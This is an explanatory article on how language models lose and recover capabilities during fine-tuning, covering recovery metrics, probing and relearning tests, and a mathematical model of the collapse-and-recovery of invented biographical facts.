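# How language models recover capabilities lost in fine-tuning, and what a single checkpoint shows

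## What damage, checkpoint and recovery mean

A language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train a model in stages. Pre-training fits it to a very large and varied body of text, which gives it most of its general knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, narrower set of examples, such as medical questions with their answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a grader scores them, and the training procedure makes the better-scored attempts more likely. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular moments, and score them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions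 with known answers.

Each training stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced, and nothing in the usual fine-tuning objective protects what those weights already encode. In a typical case, Abro and Tahir (2026, *Spectral Unforgetting*) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on medical questions. Its medical accuracy rose, but its accuracy in mathematical reasoning dropped steeply. Fine-tuning damage is a drop like this one, in which further training on something else lowers performance on earlier abilities. The term describes only the score. What happened to the knowledge behind the score is a separate question, which matters because some of these scores later recover.

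An older name for the problem is catastrophic forgetting, which goes back to experiments that Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts how they trained a small network on the 17 addition sums that contain a one until it had learned them, and then trained it on the 17 sums that contain a two. Within one to five rounds of the new sums, correct answers on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds they were at 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none right. The word "catastrophic" refers to this abruptness. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a second with the same cues also forget the first, but gradually.

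Forgetting is easy to reproduce in a language model. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with two million weights on addition, digit reversal, digit sorting and modular addition, one after the other, and its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed completely. The forgetting disappeared when they mixed in examples of the old tasks that the model had generated before each new stage. Mixing old material into new training is called replay. It mainly prevents damage, so a score that stays high under replay does not show recovery.

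Commercial-scale training usually causes less forgetting than these demonstrations did. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 30 released models with the checkpoints they started from. They found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with larger losses in areas such as cultural knowledge.

### Four routes by which a lost score returns

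The most surprising way for a model to recover a lost capability is through further training on the new data alone. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) observed this in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, using invented biographies. Recall of one set of old facts collapsed, partly recovered while the model trained only on new people, and then eroded. Because the training data contained no old facts, the recovery can only have come from knowledge that survived the collapse.

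A score can also return through training on data that is neither the forgotten content nor the data that caused the damage. Palit and colleagues cite older work on small networks, including a 1996 paper by Inman Harvey and James Stone, in which learning unrelated associations restored forgotten ones.

Brief retraining on old examples is the oldest and most direct way to test what a network has retained. Early studies of forgetting only checked whether networks still gave the right answers on old examples. French reports that Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long relearning took, and found that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly. Later work found forgetting that was harder to reverse. Researchers now retrain a network on some old examples and test it on others, because good answers on the retrained examples might be new learning.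 *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 training steps, but retraining on half of the old data brought it back to nearly 100% on separate test data. The paper uses "spurious forgetting" to mean a loss of performance in which the knowledge is still stored and can be recovered with little retraining.

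The last route involves no further training of the model. Someone edits the weights, usually by comparing the damaged checkpoint with the original. The simplest edit is a weighted average,

W* = (1 − α) · W_base + α · W_ft,

where W_base is the original set of weights, W_ft the fine-tuned set, and α a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 nothing changes; at α = 0 the original model is back. Some neighbouring methods leave the weights alone and correct what comes out of them, and researchers score these repairs in much the same way.

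If a lost ability returns during training on new data alone, that is evidence that the damaged checkpoint still held the knowledge. Recovery through averaging the checkpoint with the original weights is weaker evidence, because the ability may have come from the original weights.

### The recovery fraction

To say how much has returned, one needs the original score, the lowest score and the score now:

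recovery fraction = (score now − lowest score) / (original score − lowest score)

Suppose a model's score on a four-choice test is 60%, falls to 30% during fine-tuning and later climbs to 48%. The model has regained 18 of the 30 points it lost, so the recovery fraction is 0.6.

A model that guesses at random on a four-choice test scores 25% on average, so the lowest score, 30%, is only five percentage points above chance. Harmon and colleagues correct for guessing by assuming that the model either can answer a question or picks among its k options with equal probability. If the observed accuracy is a, the share of questions the model can answer without guessing is then (k × a − 1) / (k − 1). For the original score of 60%, that share is (4 × 0.60 − 1) / 3, or 46.7%.

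| | Original | Lowest | Now | Share of original lost at the lowest point | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 60% | 30% | 48% | 50% | 0.6 |
| Corrected for guessing | 46.7% | 6.7% | 30.7% | 86% | 0.6 |

The recovery fraction does not change, because the correction for guessing multiplies every difference between scores by the same factor, here 4/3, and the factor cancels. The measured damage rises from half of the model's ability on the raw scores to about 86% on the corrected ones. A report that gives only the recovery fraction therefore avoids the guessing problem but doesn't show how much ability the model lost.

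The raw and corrected fractions can differ when a score falls below chance, because Harmon and colleagues set any negative corrected score to zero. Had the lowest raw score been 20%, which is below chance, the raw fraction would be 0.70 and the corrected one about 0.66. A model can score below chance by losing marks for the form of its answers. The same study describes models that, after training on code, followed their answers with stretches of code, which made the answers hard to extract. The correction assumes that the model guesses evenly, which is not true in such a case.

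The correction also shows that scores on some benchmarks have little room to fall, so a small drop may be most of the drop that was possible. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) attributes only about a third of its base model's accuracy to knowledge.

Using the lowest score also creates a practical problem, because it depends on how often someone saved and tested a checkpoint. If the worst tested checkpoint in the example had scored 40%, the calculation would give 8 of the 20 lost points recovered, a fraction of 0.4, for the same model.

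### The shapes a recovery can take

After the old score falls, it can change in several ways as training continues. It may climb back steadily, as the word "recovery" suggests. It may drop sharply just as new training begins, then rebound partly or fully and hold its level, a pattern known as a stability gap. It may also collapse, recover and then erode, as in the biographies experiment. Of these patterns, only the last is a non-monotone recovery, meaning a return that reverses direction at least once. The reversal must be larger than sampling error, the variation that comes from testing on a limited number of questions.

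The score may also never return. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pre-trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on sequences with some of its rules deleted (in one setting, three of the six available for each symbol). The models used the deleted rules about half the time at first, but that share quickly fell to almost zero and stayed there for the rest of training. Yet a sequence containing a deleted rule still produced nearly the same internal state as one containing an equivalent permitted rule, and the models could still use deleted rules in the preceding text to predict what came next. Both decayed only after fine-tuning had run for orders of magnitude more steps. A score can therefore stay near zero for a long time while most of the underlying structure is intact.

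A finding that a lost capability did not return applies only to the recovery method tried. In one of their experiments with an existing language model, Palit and colleagues found that old facts stayed lost however long they trained the model on the new facts, but editing the weights restored most of the old ones.

A score from one checkpoint is not enough to tell these curves apart. Suppose a model's score starts at 60%, falls to 30%, rises to 52% and then falls to 45%. It passes through 48% three times, once in each phase. The recovery fraction is 0.6 at both the second and third crossings, although the model is improving at the second and getting worse at the third.

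### Where the fraction misleads

The recovery fraction is erratic when the original loss was small, because it divides by that loss. On a test of 200 questions, a fall from 60% to 58% is four questions, so each question that flips moves the fraction by 0.25. Abro and Tahir count a benchmark as damaged only if its score fell by at least 3 percentage points, about three times the drift they measured in their own testing. Of 126 combinations of model, fine-tuning task and benchmark, 30 were damaged by this definition, 55 improved by 3 points or more, and 41 changed by less than 3 points. Their "% healed" is the same ratio as the recovery fraction, but with the fine-tuned checkpoint's score in place of the lowest score. It can exceed 100% if the repaired model beats the original, and it is negative if the repair lowers the score further.

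Reporting recovery as a percentage of the gap can distort comparisons between models whose gaps differ in size. *Less Loss, Fixed Weights* (Yang, 2026) measured how much worse 14 further-trained models predicted web text than the models they came from, then tested a fixed correction to their output probabilities. The correction recovered 28.8% of the gap for an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B and 1.3% for a version trained further on mathematics, a ratio of about 22 to 1. But the first gap was only 0.050 nats per token (a nat is a unit of prediction error), while the second was 0.485. The correction therefore removed about 0.014 nats per token from the first gap and 0.006 from the second, a ratio of little more than 2 to 1.

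Some repairs would also have improved the undamaged model, and counting that gain as recovery inflates the recovered share. Yang therefore fits the same kind of correction to the original model and subtracts its gain, which cut the recovered share from 47% to 30% in one simulation. Another simulated model, damaged only by random noise in its output weights, still had a recovered share of 29%. A sizeable recovered share is therefore not enough to identify what kind of damage the training did.

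An average score also doesn't show which questions the model got right. If the four-choice test above has 100 questions, the 18 extra correct answers at the end could all come from the 30 questions the model lost, or some could come from questions it had never answered correctly before. The fraction is 0.6 either way, but 18 lost answers returned only in the first case. Harmon and colleagues therefore argue for counting question by question, since remembering one president does not make up for forgetting another. Their method also subtracts the changes that luck alone would produce. If two models guess independently at random on a two-choice test, the first will be right and the second wrong on a quarter of the questions on average, and those questions will appear forgotten.

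The most serious objection to the recovery fraction is that discarding the fine-tuning earns a perfect score. Restoring the original checkpoint returns every damaged benchmark to its old level, giving a fraction of exactly 1, but it also removes the new skill. Weight averaging approaches this result as α falls. Abro and Tahir therefore report separately how much of the improvement on other benchmarks survives a repair. FAPM, a method that cancels selected parts of the weight change, repaired 86.9% of the damage, the most of the seven methods they compared. It preserved −6.2% of the gains, meaning that the benchmarks fine-tuning had improved ended up, on average, slightly below their original scores. Their own method repaired a little less of the damage, 80.9%, but kept 73.1% of the gains, which plainly makes it the better repair.

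*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) guards against reversion in a similar way. Its repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average general score and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' score in the new domain, so they had not simply returned to the old weights. The 93.4% is the present score divided by the original one, which is different from a recovery fraction. By the same measure, the model in the worked example stands at 80%, though its recovery fraction is 0.6, and it stood at 50% at its lowest point, before any recovery.

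## Tests of whether a lost capability is erased or hidden

When a model's score on an old task collapses, either training has overwritten the knowledge behind it, or the weights still hold that knowledge but the model no longer uses it. The score looks the same in both cases, so researchers try to tell them apart by changing the prompt, reading the model's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute as they process a text), or briefly retraining the model on old examples, which is called a relearning test. Each of these tests can also succeed, to some degree, on a model that never had the ability. A positive result is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge until researchers have run the same test on such a model or ruled out that explanation in another way.

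### Changing the prompt

For this test, researchers collect questions that the original model answered correctly and the damaged one gets wrong. They reword the questions or add text, then ask the damaged model again. Its weights stay fixed, so a correct answer must come either from what the model still holds or from the added text.

Palit and colleagues credit Kotha and colleagues (2024) with showing that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) say the same group's work supports their own conclusion that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities.

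*Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) measures how often models can recover lost answers. For each task, the researchers sampled 100 questions that a model had answered correctly before further training and incorrectly afterwards. When they appended a string of text unrelated to the task, the models answered about 90% of the sampled questions correctly.

In one example, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the right answer was "entailment". The damaged model answered "Health and Wellness", a topic label from another task in its training. With the suffix, it answered "entailment" again. An error like this suggests that the model was doing the wrong task, and gives little evidence of whether it could still do the right one.

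The suffixes came from GCG, an automatic search that swaps tokens in the suffix until a chosen target text becomes likely. The researchers tried three targets: the correct answer, part of a correct explanation, and part of the explanation that the model had given before the damage. Each target therefore gave the search the answer or part of the reasoning towards it. People also use this kind of search to make models write things they would normally refuse to, so a suffix can do more than point a model to the right task. Running the same search on a model that never learned the task would show how much of the 90% the search can produce by itself.

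Guessing could also account for some of the recovery. The entailment task has only three possible answers, so a suffix that merely restored the right set of labels would get about a third of the questions right, which is still far below 90%. If no prompt restores the capability, that is only weak evidence that it was erased, because nobody can try every prompt.

A related test changes the scoring but not the prompt. In Palit and colleagues' biographies experiment, the possible answers fell into two halves, and all the answers to the new facts were in one half. At its lowest point, the model recalled only 12% of the old facts whose answers were in the other half. Yet for 86% of those facts, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in its own half. Halving the number of candidates only doubles the success rate of guessing, which can't explain a rise from 12% to 86%. The model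 could still tell the old answers apart, but a common shift in its internal representations favoured the half containing the new answers. After 500 steps of fine-tuning, the 86% had fallen to 83%, so the model was also losing a little of the ordering.

### Probing internal activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of a text from a model's activations. Researchers freeze the model, run many texts through it, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe on them. They then test the probe on new texts. They usually use a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted activations, because a more powerful one might learn the task by itself.

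Jain and colleagues used probes on small models that they had trained to count letters in artificial strings. In one version, pre-training consisted almost entirely of counting the letter *a*, and fine-tuning then trained the model to count *b*. The researchers made *b* occur exactly one more time than *a* in each fine-tuning string, so a model could answer correctly by counting the *a*s and adding one. They call a small addition like this on top of an old ability a "wrapper".

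After fine-tuning, accuracy at counting *a* fell quickly. But in most settings a linear probe could still read the number of *a*s from the activations, about as well as it could in the original model. The probe did worse only when the researchers combined the shortcut with the higher of their two fine-tuning learning rates. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.)

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model can use it. To test that, Jain and colleagues searched for the neurons whose removal most improved performance on the old task. In models fine-tuned at the lower learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought back the ability to count *a* and made the counting of *b* worse. The search was guided by the old task, but deleting so few neurons is very unlikely to create a counting ability from nothing.

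It is not so surprising that the model can still count *a*s, since its shortcut is to count them and add one. The result is good evidence about old abilities that the new task still uses, but weaker evidence about those it doesn't.

Probes also need a comparison, because activations carry a lot of information about the input text whatever the model has learned. In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues pre-trained models on simple children's stories, some with plot twists, and then used three fine-tuning procedures to stop the models from writing twists. They probed these models for twists and compared the probe's accuracy with an upper bound from a model pre-trained with twists but not fine-tuned, and a lower bound from a model pre-trained without twists. At the lower fine-tuning learning rate, none of the three procedures removed a meaningful amount of the information about twists. At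 the higher rate, the pattern was similar but weaker.

When a linear probe fails, the information may be gone, or it may have changed into a form that a weighted sum cannot pick up.

### The relearning test in the biography experiment

In a relearning test, unlike a probe, the model itself has to produce the answers. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, by Junhao Zheng and three co-authors, introduced the term "spurious forgetting" and contains the cleanest example of such a test.

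They generated 200,000 fictional people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and an employer's city. They pre-trained a model from random weights for 80,000 steps on short biographies of 100,000 of these people. In the next stage, called Task 0, the model learned to answer questions such as where a given person studied. Task 0 covered only people from the biographies (the first 50,000, according to the paper's appendix), so it taught a question-and-answer format and no new facts. In Task 1, the model trained on the same kinds of question about 20,000 people who were not in the biographies, so it had to learn the facts from the questions and answers.

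Accuracy on the Task 0 questions fell to around 10% in the first 150 steps of Task 1. Each step used 48 questions, so by then the model had seen at most 6% of Task 1's 120,000 questions. Zheng and colleagues thought it implausible that so little training could have destroyed the facts.

The relearning test was applied to checkpoints from throughout training. Each checkpoint was retrained with a single pass over half of the Task 0 questions, then tested on the other half. The score after retraining stayed near 100% while the score without it fell sharply, and it was still 96% at the end of Task 1. Without retraining, the final model gave the exact answer to only 11% of the Task 0 questions.

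The 96% counts as recovery rather than new learning because the researchers made up the data, drawing each person's details at random. Knowing where one person studied therefore doesn't help a model predict where another did. A model without the facts would have to guess one university out of 300, or one major out of 100. The employer's city is a partial exception, since it follows from the employer, but the model still has to know the employer. Retraining on half of the questions can restore the habit of answering in the right format, but it can't teach the model the answers to the other half.

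The graph of the collapse shows first-token accuracy, which checks only the first token of each answer, while the relearned scores require the whole answer. First-token scoring is more lenient, since 115 of the 300 universities start with "University of", so the mismatch makes the recovery look smaller, if anything. Because the two curves use different measures, they should not be combined into one recovery fraction.

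Zheng and colleagues also give a formal definition. Let task A be the old task and task B the new one. Forgetting of A is spurious if two conditions hold:

1. After training on B, the model's loss (its prediction error) on A is much higher than before.
2. Some further training, on data that share no knowledge with A or B, returns the loss on A to its original value.

Read strictly, the second condition requires full recovery, and 96% falls slightly short. Task 1 may have destroyed the missing 4% of facts, or one pass of retraining may have failed to bring them back. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

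The effect was weak when each new task covered only 20 or 200 people, because there was little forgetting, and clearer with 2,000. It persisted over a sequence of five tasks and when the new questions had a different form. The researchers also checked whether the collapse was due to instability at the start of training. With the same optimiser and progressively lower learning rates, the collapse came after about 200, 600 and 1,000 steps, so it isn't tied to the start of training.

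### Task alignment and knowledge

Zheng and colleagues summarise their explanation in a formula:

Task Performance = Task Alignment + Underlying Knowledge

Task alignment here means the ability to apply existing knowledge to a particular kind of task, and is unrelated to the alignment of a model's values. The plus sign is only a loose description, because a correct answer seems to need both parts at once. At the bottom of the collapse, the model had nearly all of the knowledge but scored about 10%.

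The researchers compared how different stages of training changed the weights to see where alignment was lost. The change to a weight matrix is itself a matrix, and its columns span the space of directions in which it can move the layer's output. The researchers computed these spaces for pairs of stages and measured the angles between them. An angle near 0° means that both stages changed the weights within the same space, and an angle near 90° means that the two spaces have almost nothing in common. The first 150 steps of Task 1 stayed close to the space that Task 0 had used. Later steps moved to a distinctly different space, especially in the bottom layers, nearest the input.

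Zheng and colleagues conclude that the first 150 steps undo the alignment from Task 0. The angles alone don't establish this, because a change and its exact reversal span the same space. Their map of the loss is better support, because it shows that at the start of Task 1, the direction that lowers the loss on the new questions is opposite to the one that lowers it on the old questions.

If the drop in Task 0 accuracy starts in the bottom layers, keeping those layers fixed during Task 1 should reduce it. The researchers called this method Freeze. When they froze the bottom seven layers and stopped training once Task 1 accuracy passed 99%, Task 0 accuracy was 44%, compared with 11% for ordinary fine-tuning. None of the other methods they tried without stored old data exceeded 23% on Task 0 at a comparable Task 1 accuracy. Replaying 20% of the old data gave 77%.

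Freeze is useful, but it is only indirect evidence for the theory, because any method that limits how far the weights move is likely to preserve old scores, whether the damage would have hidden the knowledge or overwritten it. Freeze also leaves much of the problem unsolved, since its 44% is well below the 96% that relearning reached. It can also hurt when a model has to learn new facts. On a test of factual edits to Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, freezing one layer after the first round of edits raised the success rate from 62% to 71%, but freezing six layers throughout lowered it to 51%.

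### The control model that never had the ability

The biography experiment doesn't need a separate control because its facts are arbitrary. But if a model that has lost the ability to add is retrained on half of a set of addition problems, good results on the other half may only show that it has learned addition again, since the retraining examples teach the rule that the test requires. Testing for a lost skill therefore requires a second model that never had the skill and receives the same retraining. If the damaged model improves faster, the difference is evidence that it had kept something of the skill.

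Jain and colleagues use a relearning test they call reverse fine-tuning, in which they pre-train and fine-tune a model, then train it again on data of the original kind. For the letter-counting models, the control had learned to count *b* in pre-training and then had to learn to count *a*. It reached perfect accuracy only after 4,500 steps, and only at the higher learning rate. Models whose pre-training had included plenty of examples of both letters recovered the old task within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models whose pre-training had included almost no *b* took about 3,000 steps, somewhat faster than the control.

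The story models are an even clearer example of why the control matters. Jain and colleagues retrained them to write twists and used a GPT-3.5-based classifier to count the stories that contained one. Filtering combined with randomisation suppressed twists the most, reducing them to 12% of stories, the same rate as the control.

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
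|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists removed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists removed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

In the final column, the model that never had the ability did as well as the damaged models in the top two rows, so the final scores alone don't show that the lost ability came back. The evidence that it survived is in the earlier columns, where both damaged models were ahead. A relearning test on a skill therefore has to be short or record progress along the way, because with enough training the control catches up.

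These percentages are rough. Nearly every figure the researchers report for this experiment is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on very few stories. With 16 stories, the gap between 56% and 31% would be four stories. The evidence for retention looks stronger across the whole experiment, since all six combinations of removal procedure and learning rate were ahead of the control at 30 steps, though four of the six had also started ahead of it. The loss curves also support retention, because the damaged models' loss on stories with twists fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

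The control was an imperfect match because it went straight from pre-training without twists to learning them. The other models first went through a removal stage, which could have made them quicker or slower to retrain. A closer control would go through that stage too. For a large commercial model, the bigger obstacle is cost, because a true control requires repeating pre-training without the ability in question. Researchers can avoid this expense by using invented facts, which is one reason so much of the evidence on hidden knowledge comes from fictional biographies.

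### Evidence that some losses are real

Forgetting may still sometimes be real. The best general argument for real loss is that a model has limited storage space. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store about two to four bits per weight. At that rate, a model with six million weights holds between 1.5 and 3 megabytes. If pre-training has already filled that space, the model can't take in new information without losing some of the old.

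The researchers tested this by pre-training small models on English and Spanish text, then fine-tuning them on Spanish with a penalty for any change in the model's predictions on text it had generated earlier. A model pre-trained on only 20 tokens per weight improved in Spanish without getting worse at English. A model of the same size pre-trained on 17,000 tokens per weight lost some English with each gain in Spanish. When the researchers strengthened the penalty, small or heavily trained models stopped forgetting but failed to reach the target level in Spanish, even after 100 passes through the data. This matters in practice because developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight to make them cheap to run.

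Lack of space doesn't explain all forgetting. In another experiment, Marek and colleagues pre-trained models to the same level in English and fine-tuned them to the same level in Spanish, varying only the learning rates. A lower rate in fine-tuning or a higher rate in pre-training led to less forgetting. Since every model ended up equally good at Spanish, some of the forgetting must have come from how the models were trained rather than from what they had to learn.

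They measured forgetting by performance on old data and ran no relearning test, so a higher loss on English could include some knowledge that was only hidden. The capacity argument makes it likely that a full model overwrites something, but doesn't show which losses are permanent. Most of the models were also tiny, with at most 46 million weights.

In *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) fine-tuned BERT, an older language model with 12 layers, on several tasks and then used probes to look for lost linguistic knowledge. One probe was used to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped, and its accuracy on the original model's last layer was 83%. After BERT was fine-tuned to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, with five passes through 364,000 question pairs, the probe's accuracy was 54%, barely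 above chance. With only 7,000 of those pairs, it was 78%.

The number of training steps mattered more than the variety of examples. When the researchers trained the model on 7,000 pairs, but for as many steps as one pass through the full set, the probe scored almost exactly the same as after the full set. This is a reason for caution about the biography result, because a relearning test after 150 steps and one after 100,000 steps may produce very different results for the same ability.

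The researchers then tested whether further fine-tuning could reverse the changes. It could for a grammar task with 8,500 examples and a sentiment task with 67,000. Whichever task came last, the probe results returned to what that task normally produces. But after training on the 364,000 question pairs, training on a similar task with just 3,600 pairs barely changed the probe results. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that how much can be recovered depends on the sizes of the two datasets.

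This suggests lasting damage but doesn't show that the knowledge was erased. The smaller task had about a hundredth as many examples, which may have been too few to undo the changes. It also didn't directly teach the model about swapped words. A stronger test would be to retrain the damaged model on swapped-word examples and see whether it learned them faster than a model that had never encoded word order.

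## Recovery while training continues on the new data alone

In Palit and colleagues' biography experiment, recall partly returned without the old examples that a relearning test needs. To explain this, they built a network small enough to analyse with equations, then checked the explanation in larger models.

### Two sets of new people

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, had already found, with similar invented biographies, that fine-tuning a model on new people quickly corrupts what it has stored about others. Palit and colleagues also controlled which answers the new facts could have. Each person has six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and each attribute has between 127 and 221 possible values. They split these values at random into two halves. They then trained a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language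 models, on two sets of 2,000 people together until it recalled every fact. The people in set A had values only from one half, and the people in set B had values only from the other.

Next they fine-tuned the model on 500 new people. In one version, set C, the new people's values came from both halves, while in the other, set B′, they came only from the half that B uses. Fine-tuning on C caused a slow, steady decline in recall of both A and B. Fine-tuning on B′ had little effect on recall of B at first, but recall of A went through the phases that Palit and colleagues call collapse, recovery and erosion. Recall of A was lowest well before the model had learned the new facts, and it partly recovered as the model learned them.

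Their main Transformer leaves out the MLP blocks, layers that standard language models have and that appear to store many of their facts. When the researchers put these blocks back, recall of A fell from 100% to 53% at step 30, climbed to 93%, and then declined to 75%. The recovery fraction was therefore 0.85 at its peak and 0.47 after the decline. Fine-tuning the same model on C caused steady forgetting but left recall of the old facts at 94% after 1,000 steps, so the run with partial recovery still ended with more forgetting.

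Using invented people also rules out a simpler explanation for the recovery, that the new data repeat parts of the old. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that this happens with natural text, where some emails a model had stopped reproducing became extractable again when later training data shared word sequences with them. In the biography experiment, the new people share sentence templates with the people in A, but none of their answers.

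### A small network that forgets in the same way

An associative memory is a system that stores pairs of keys and values and returns the value when given the key. Here the key stands for the question (whose birthplace?) and the value for its answer. Palit and colleagues represent the key of fact i as a vector, a list of d numbers:

k_i = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e_i

The vector μ is the same for every fact, e_i is a random vector specific to fact i, and both have length 1. The number α sets how much the keys have in common, from sharing nothing at α = 0 to being identical at α = 1. Real questions about different people's birthplaces use much the same words, so a realistic α is above zero.

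The network has two layers:

h_i = W₁ k_i

p_i = softmax(W₂ · RMS(h_i))

The first weight matrix, W₁, turns the key into a hidden state h_i, the network's internal representation of the fact. RMS normalisation then rescales every hidden state to length √d. The second weight matrix, W₂, is the readout, which turns the normalised state into a logit, or raw score, for every possible answer. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

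Because the length of a hidden state is fixed, anything that training adds to it shrinks what was there before. Suppose the part that identifies one fact has length 1, and training adds a component of length 2 at right angles to it. The total length is then √(1 + 4), or about 2.24, so normalisation shrinks the identifying part to 1/2.24, or about 45%, of its original length.

In the simulations, the vectors have 128 numbers, α is 0.5, and the 32 possible answers are split into two halves of 16. Sets A, B and B′ contain 128 facts each. Palit and colleagues trained the network on A and B until it recalled at least 99% of both, then trained it on B′ alone. Recall of A fell to 17%, recovered to about 56%, and had slipped to 51% after 5,000 steps.

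### Why the old hidden states move together

For each new fact b, training computes an error vector δ_b, which is the direction in which moving the hidden state would increase the loss fastest. It then changes W₁ so that h_b moves the opposite way. But all facts use the same W₁, so every other hidden state moves as well, in proportion to the overlap between its key and the key of b. With n_B new facts, the hidden state of an old fact a changes at the rate

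dh_a/dt = −(1/n_B) · Σ_b (k_b · k_a) δ_b

where k_b · k_a is the overlap (the dot product of the two keys). Multiplying out the key formula gives an overlap of α plus some random terms. These are small, because random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles to one another. With the simulation's values, the overlap is 0.5, give or take about 0.08. The random terms also vary in sign from one new fact to the next, so they mostly cancel in the sum. Replacing every overlap by α leaves

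dh_a/dt ≈ −α · δ̄_B

where δ̄_B is the average error of the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact a is, so all the old hidden states move in the same direction at the same speed. This movement is the common shift. In the simulations, the approximation reproduced the exact update of the old states to within 16% until the end of the collapse.

The common shift is large only if the errors on the new facts don't cancel when averaged. Early in fine-tuning, they don't cancel, for two reasons. First, the network spreads its predictions for the new keys over both halves of the answers, while all the correct answers lie in one half, so every error pushes towards that half. Second, the network initially gives confident wrong answers to all the new facts. With normalisation, adding a shared component quickly reduces this confidence, because it shrinks the part of each state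 that points to the wrong answer.

As in the Transformer, answers from the half that contains the new answers outrank the correct answers to the facts in A, but the ranking within A's own half mostly stays intact. At the lowest point, the correct answer still ranked first within that half for 93% of the facts in A. The collapse doesn't affect the facts in B because their answers are in the half that the shift favours.

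All this happens quickly because the part of the error that the new facts share moves every hidden state with weight α, which is 0.5. A single new fact's error moves its own hidden state with weight 1/n_B, which is 1/128 in the simulations and so 64 times smaller. The network therefore learns which half the new answers are in long before it learns which answer belongs to which fact.

### Why the shift grows and then shrinks

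Palit and colleagues measure the common shift by its size s, the distance that the average hidden state of A has moved since fine-tuning began. To get a simple equation, they assume that all new facts have the same component s along the direction of the shift, and that the rest of each hidden state, its individual part, has the same length σ. Then

ds/dt = α√d · σ(σ·γ_sh − s·γ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

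The shared margin, γ_sh, is how much more the shift direction adds to the logits of the new facts' correct answers than to those of the network's current predictions. The individual margin, γ_ind, is the same quantity for the individual parts. It is negative while those parts point to wrong answers and positive once they point to the right ones.

Everything outside the brackets is positive, so the sign of σ·γ_sh − s·γ_ind determines whether the shift grows or shrinks. The table shows some cases with σ = 1.

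| Shift s | Shared margin | Individual margin | σ·γ_sh − s·γ_ind | Effect on the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | begins to grow |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | +2 | grows |
| 2 | 0 | +1 | −2 | shrinks at the same rate |
| 0.1 | +0.1 | +1 | 0 | stays where it is |

At s = 2, the denominator is 5^(3/2) ≈ 11.2, so the shift grows or shrinks at a rate of (2/11.2)α√d ≈ 0.18α√d. With the simulation's α and d, this is about one unit of length per unit of time.

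The individual margin has no effect when s is zero, so only a positive shared margin can start the shift. The shared margin soon falls close to zero, because the shift direction can move probability between the two halves but can't pick out the right answer within one. After that, the individual margin determines whether the shift grows or shrinks. While the individual parts point to wrong answers, a larger shift reduces the loss by making them smaller, so training increases the shift. This growth speeds up as s increases, as long as s is below about 0.7σ. Once the individual parts point to the right answers, the shift suppresses information the network needs, so training reduces the shift. This also helps the old facts, because W₁ moves their hidden states along with those of the new facts.

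When the researchers dropped the equal-length assumption, the equation matched the size of the shift in the simulated network to within 1% of the shift's range. They gave the equation the margins measured at each training step, so the fit supports their account of how the shift responds to learning, but the equation doesn't predict how long the learning will take.

### Removing each ingredient

The explanation depends on shared keys, new answers concentrated in one half, and normalisation. Palit and colleagues tested each by removing it. As they reduced α, the collapse slowed until only gradual forgetting remained. This fits the formula, in which the common shift is proportional to α.

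When the new answers came from both halves, forgetting was again only gradual. The old hidden states still moved together, nearly as far as before, but the movement pushed the logits of A towards the other half's answers only about a tenth as strongly. A large common movement therefore hides old facts only if it points towards answers that compete with theirs.

When normalisation was removed or replaced with a different non-linear function (ReLU), the network lost the facts in A and never recovered them. Removing normalisation takes the individual margin out of the equation, which becomes ds/dt = α·γ_sh. Nothing then reduces the shift once the network has learned the new facts.

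### Why the recovery is incomplete

Errors on the new facts drive the reduction in the shift, so the reduction slows as the network learns those facts and stops before the shift is gone. The readout matrix also learns a bias towards the new answers, and nothing reverses this bias later. Keeping the readout fixed during fine-tuning raised the recovered accuracy from 56% to 61%.

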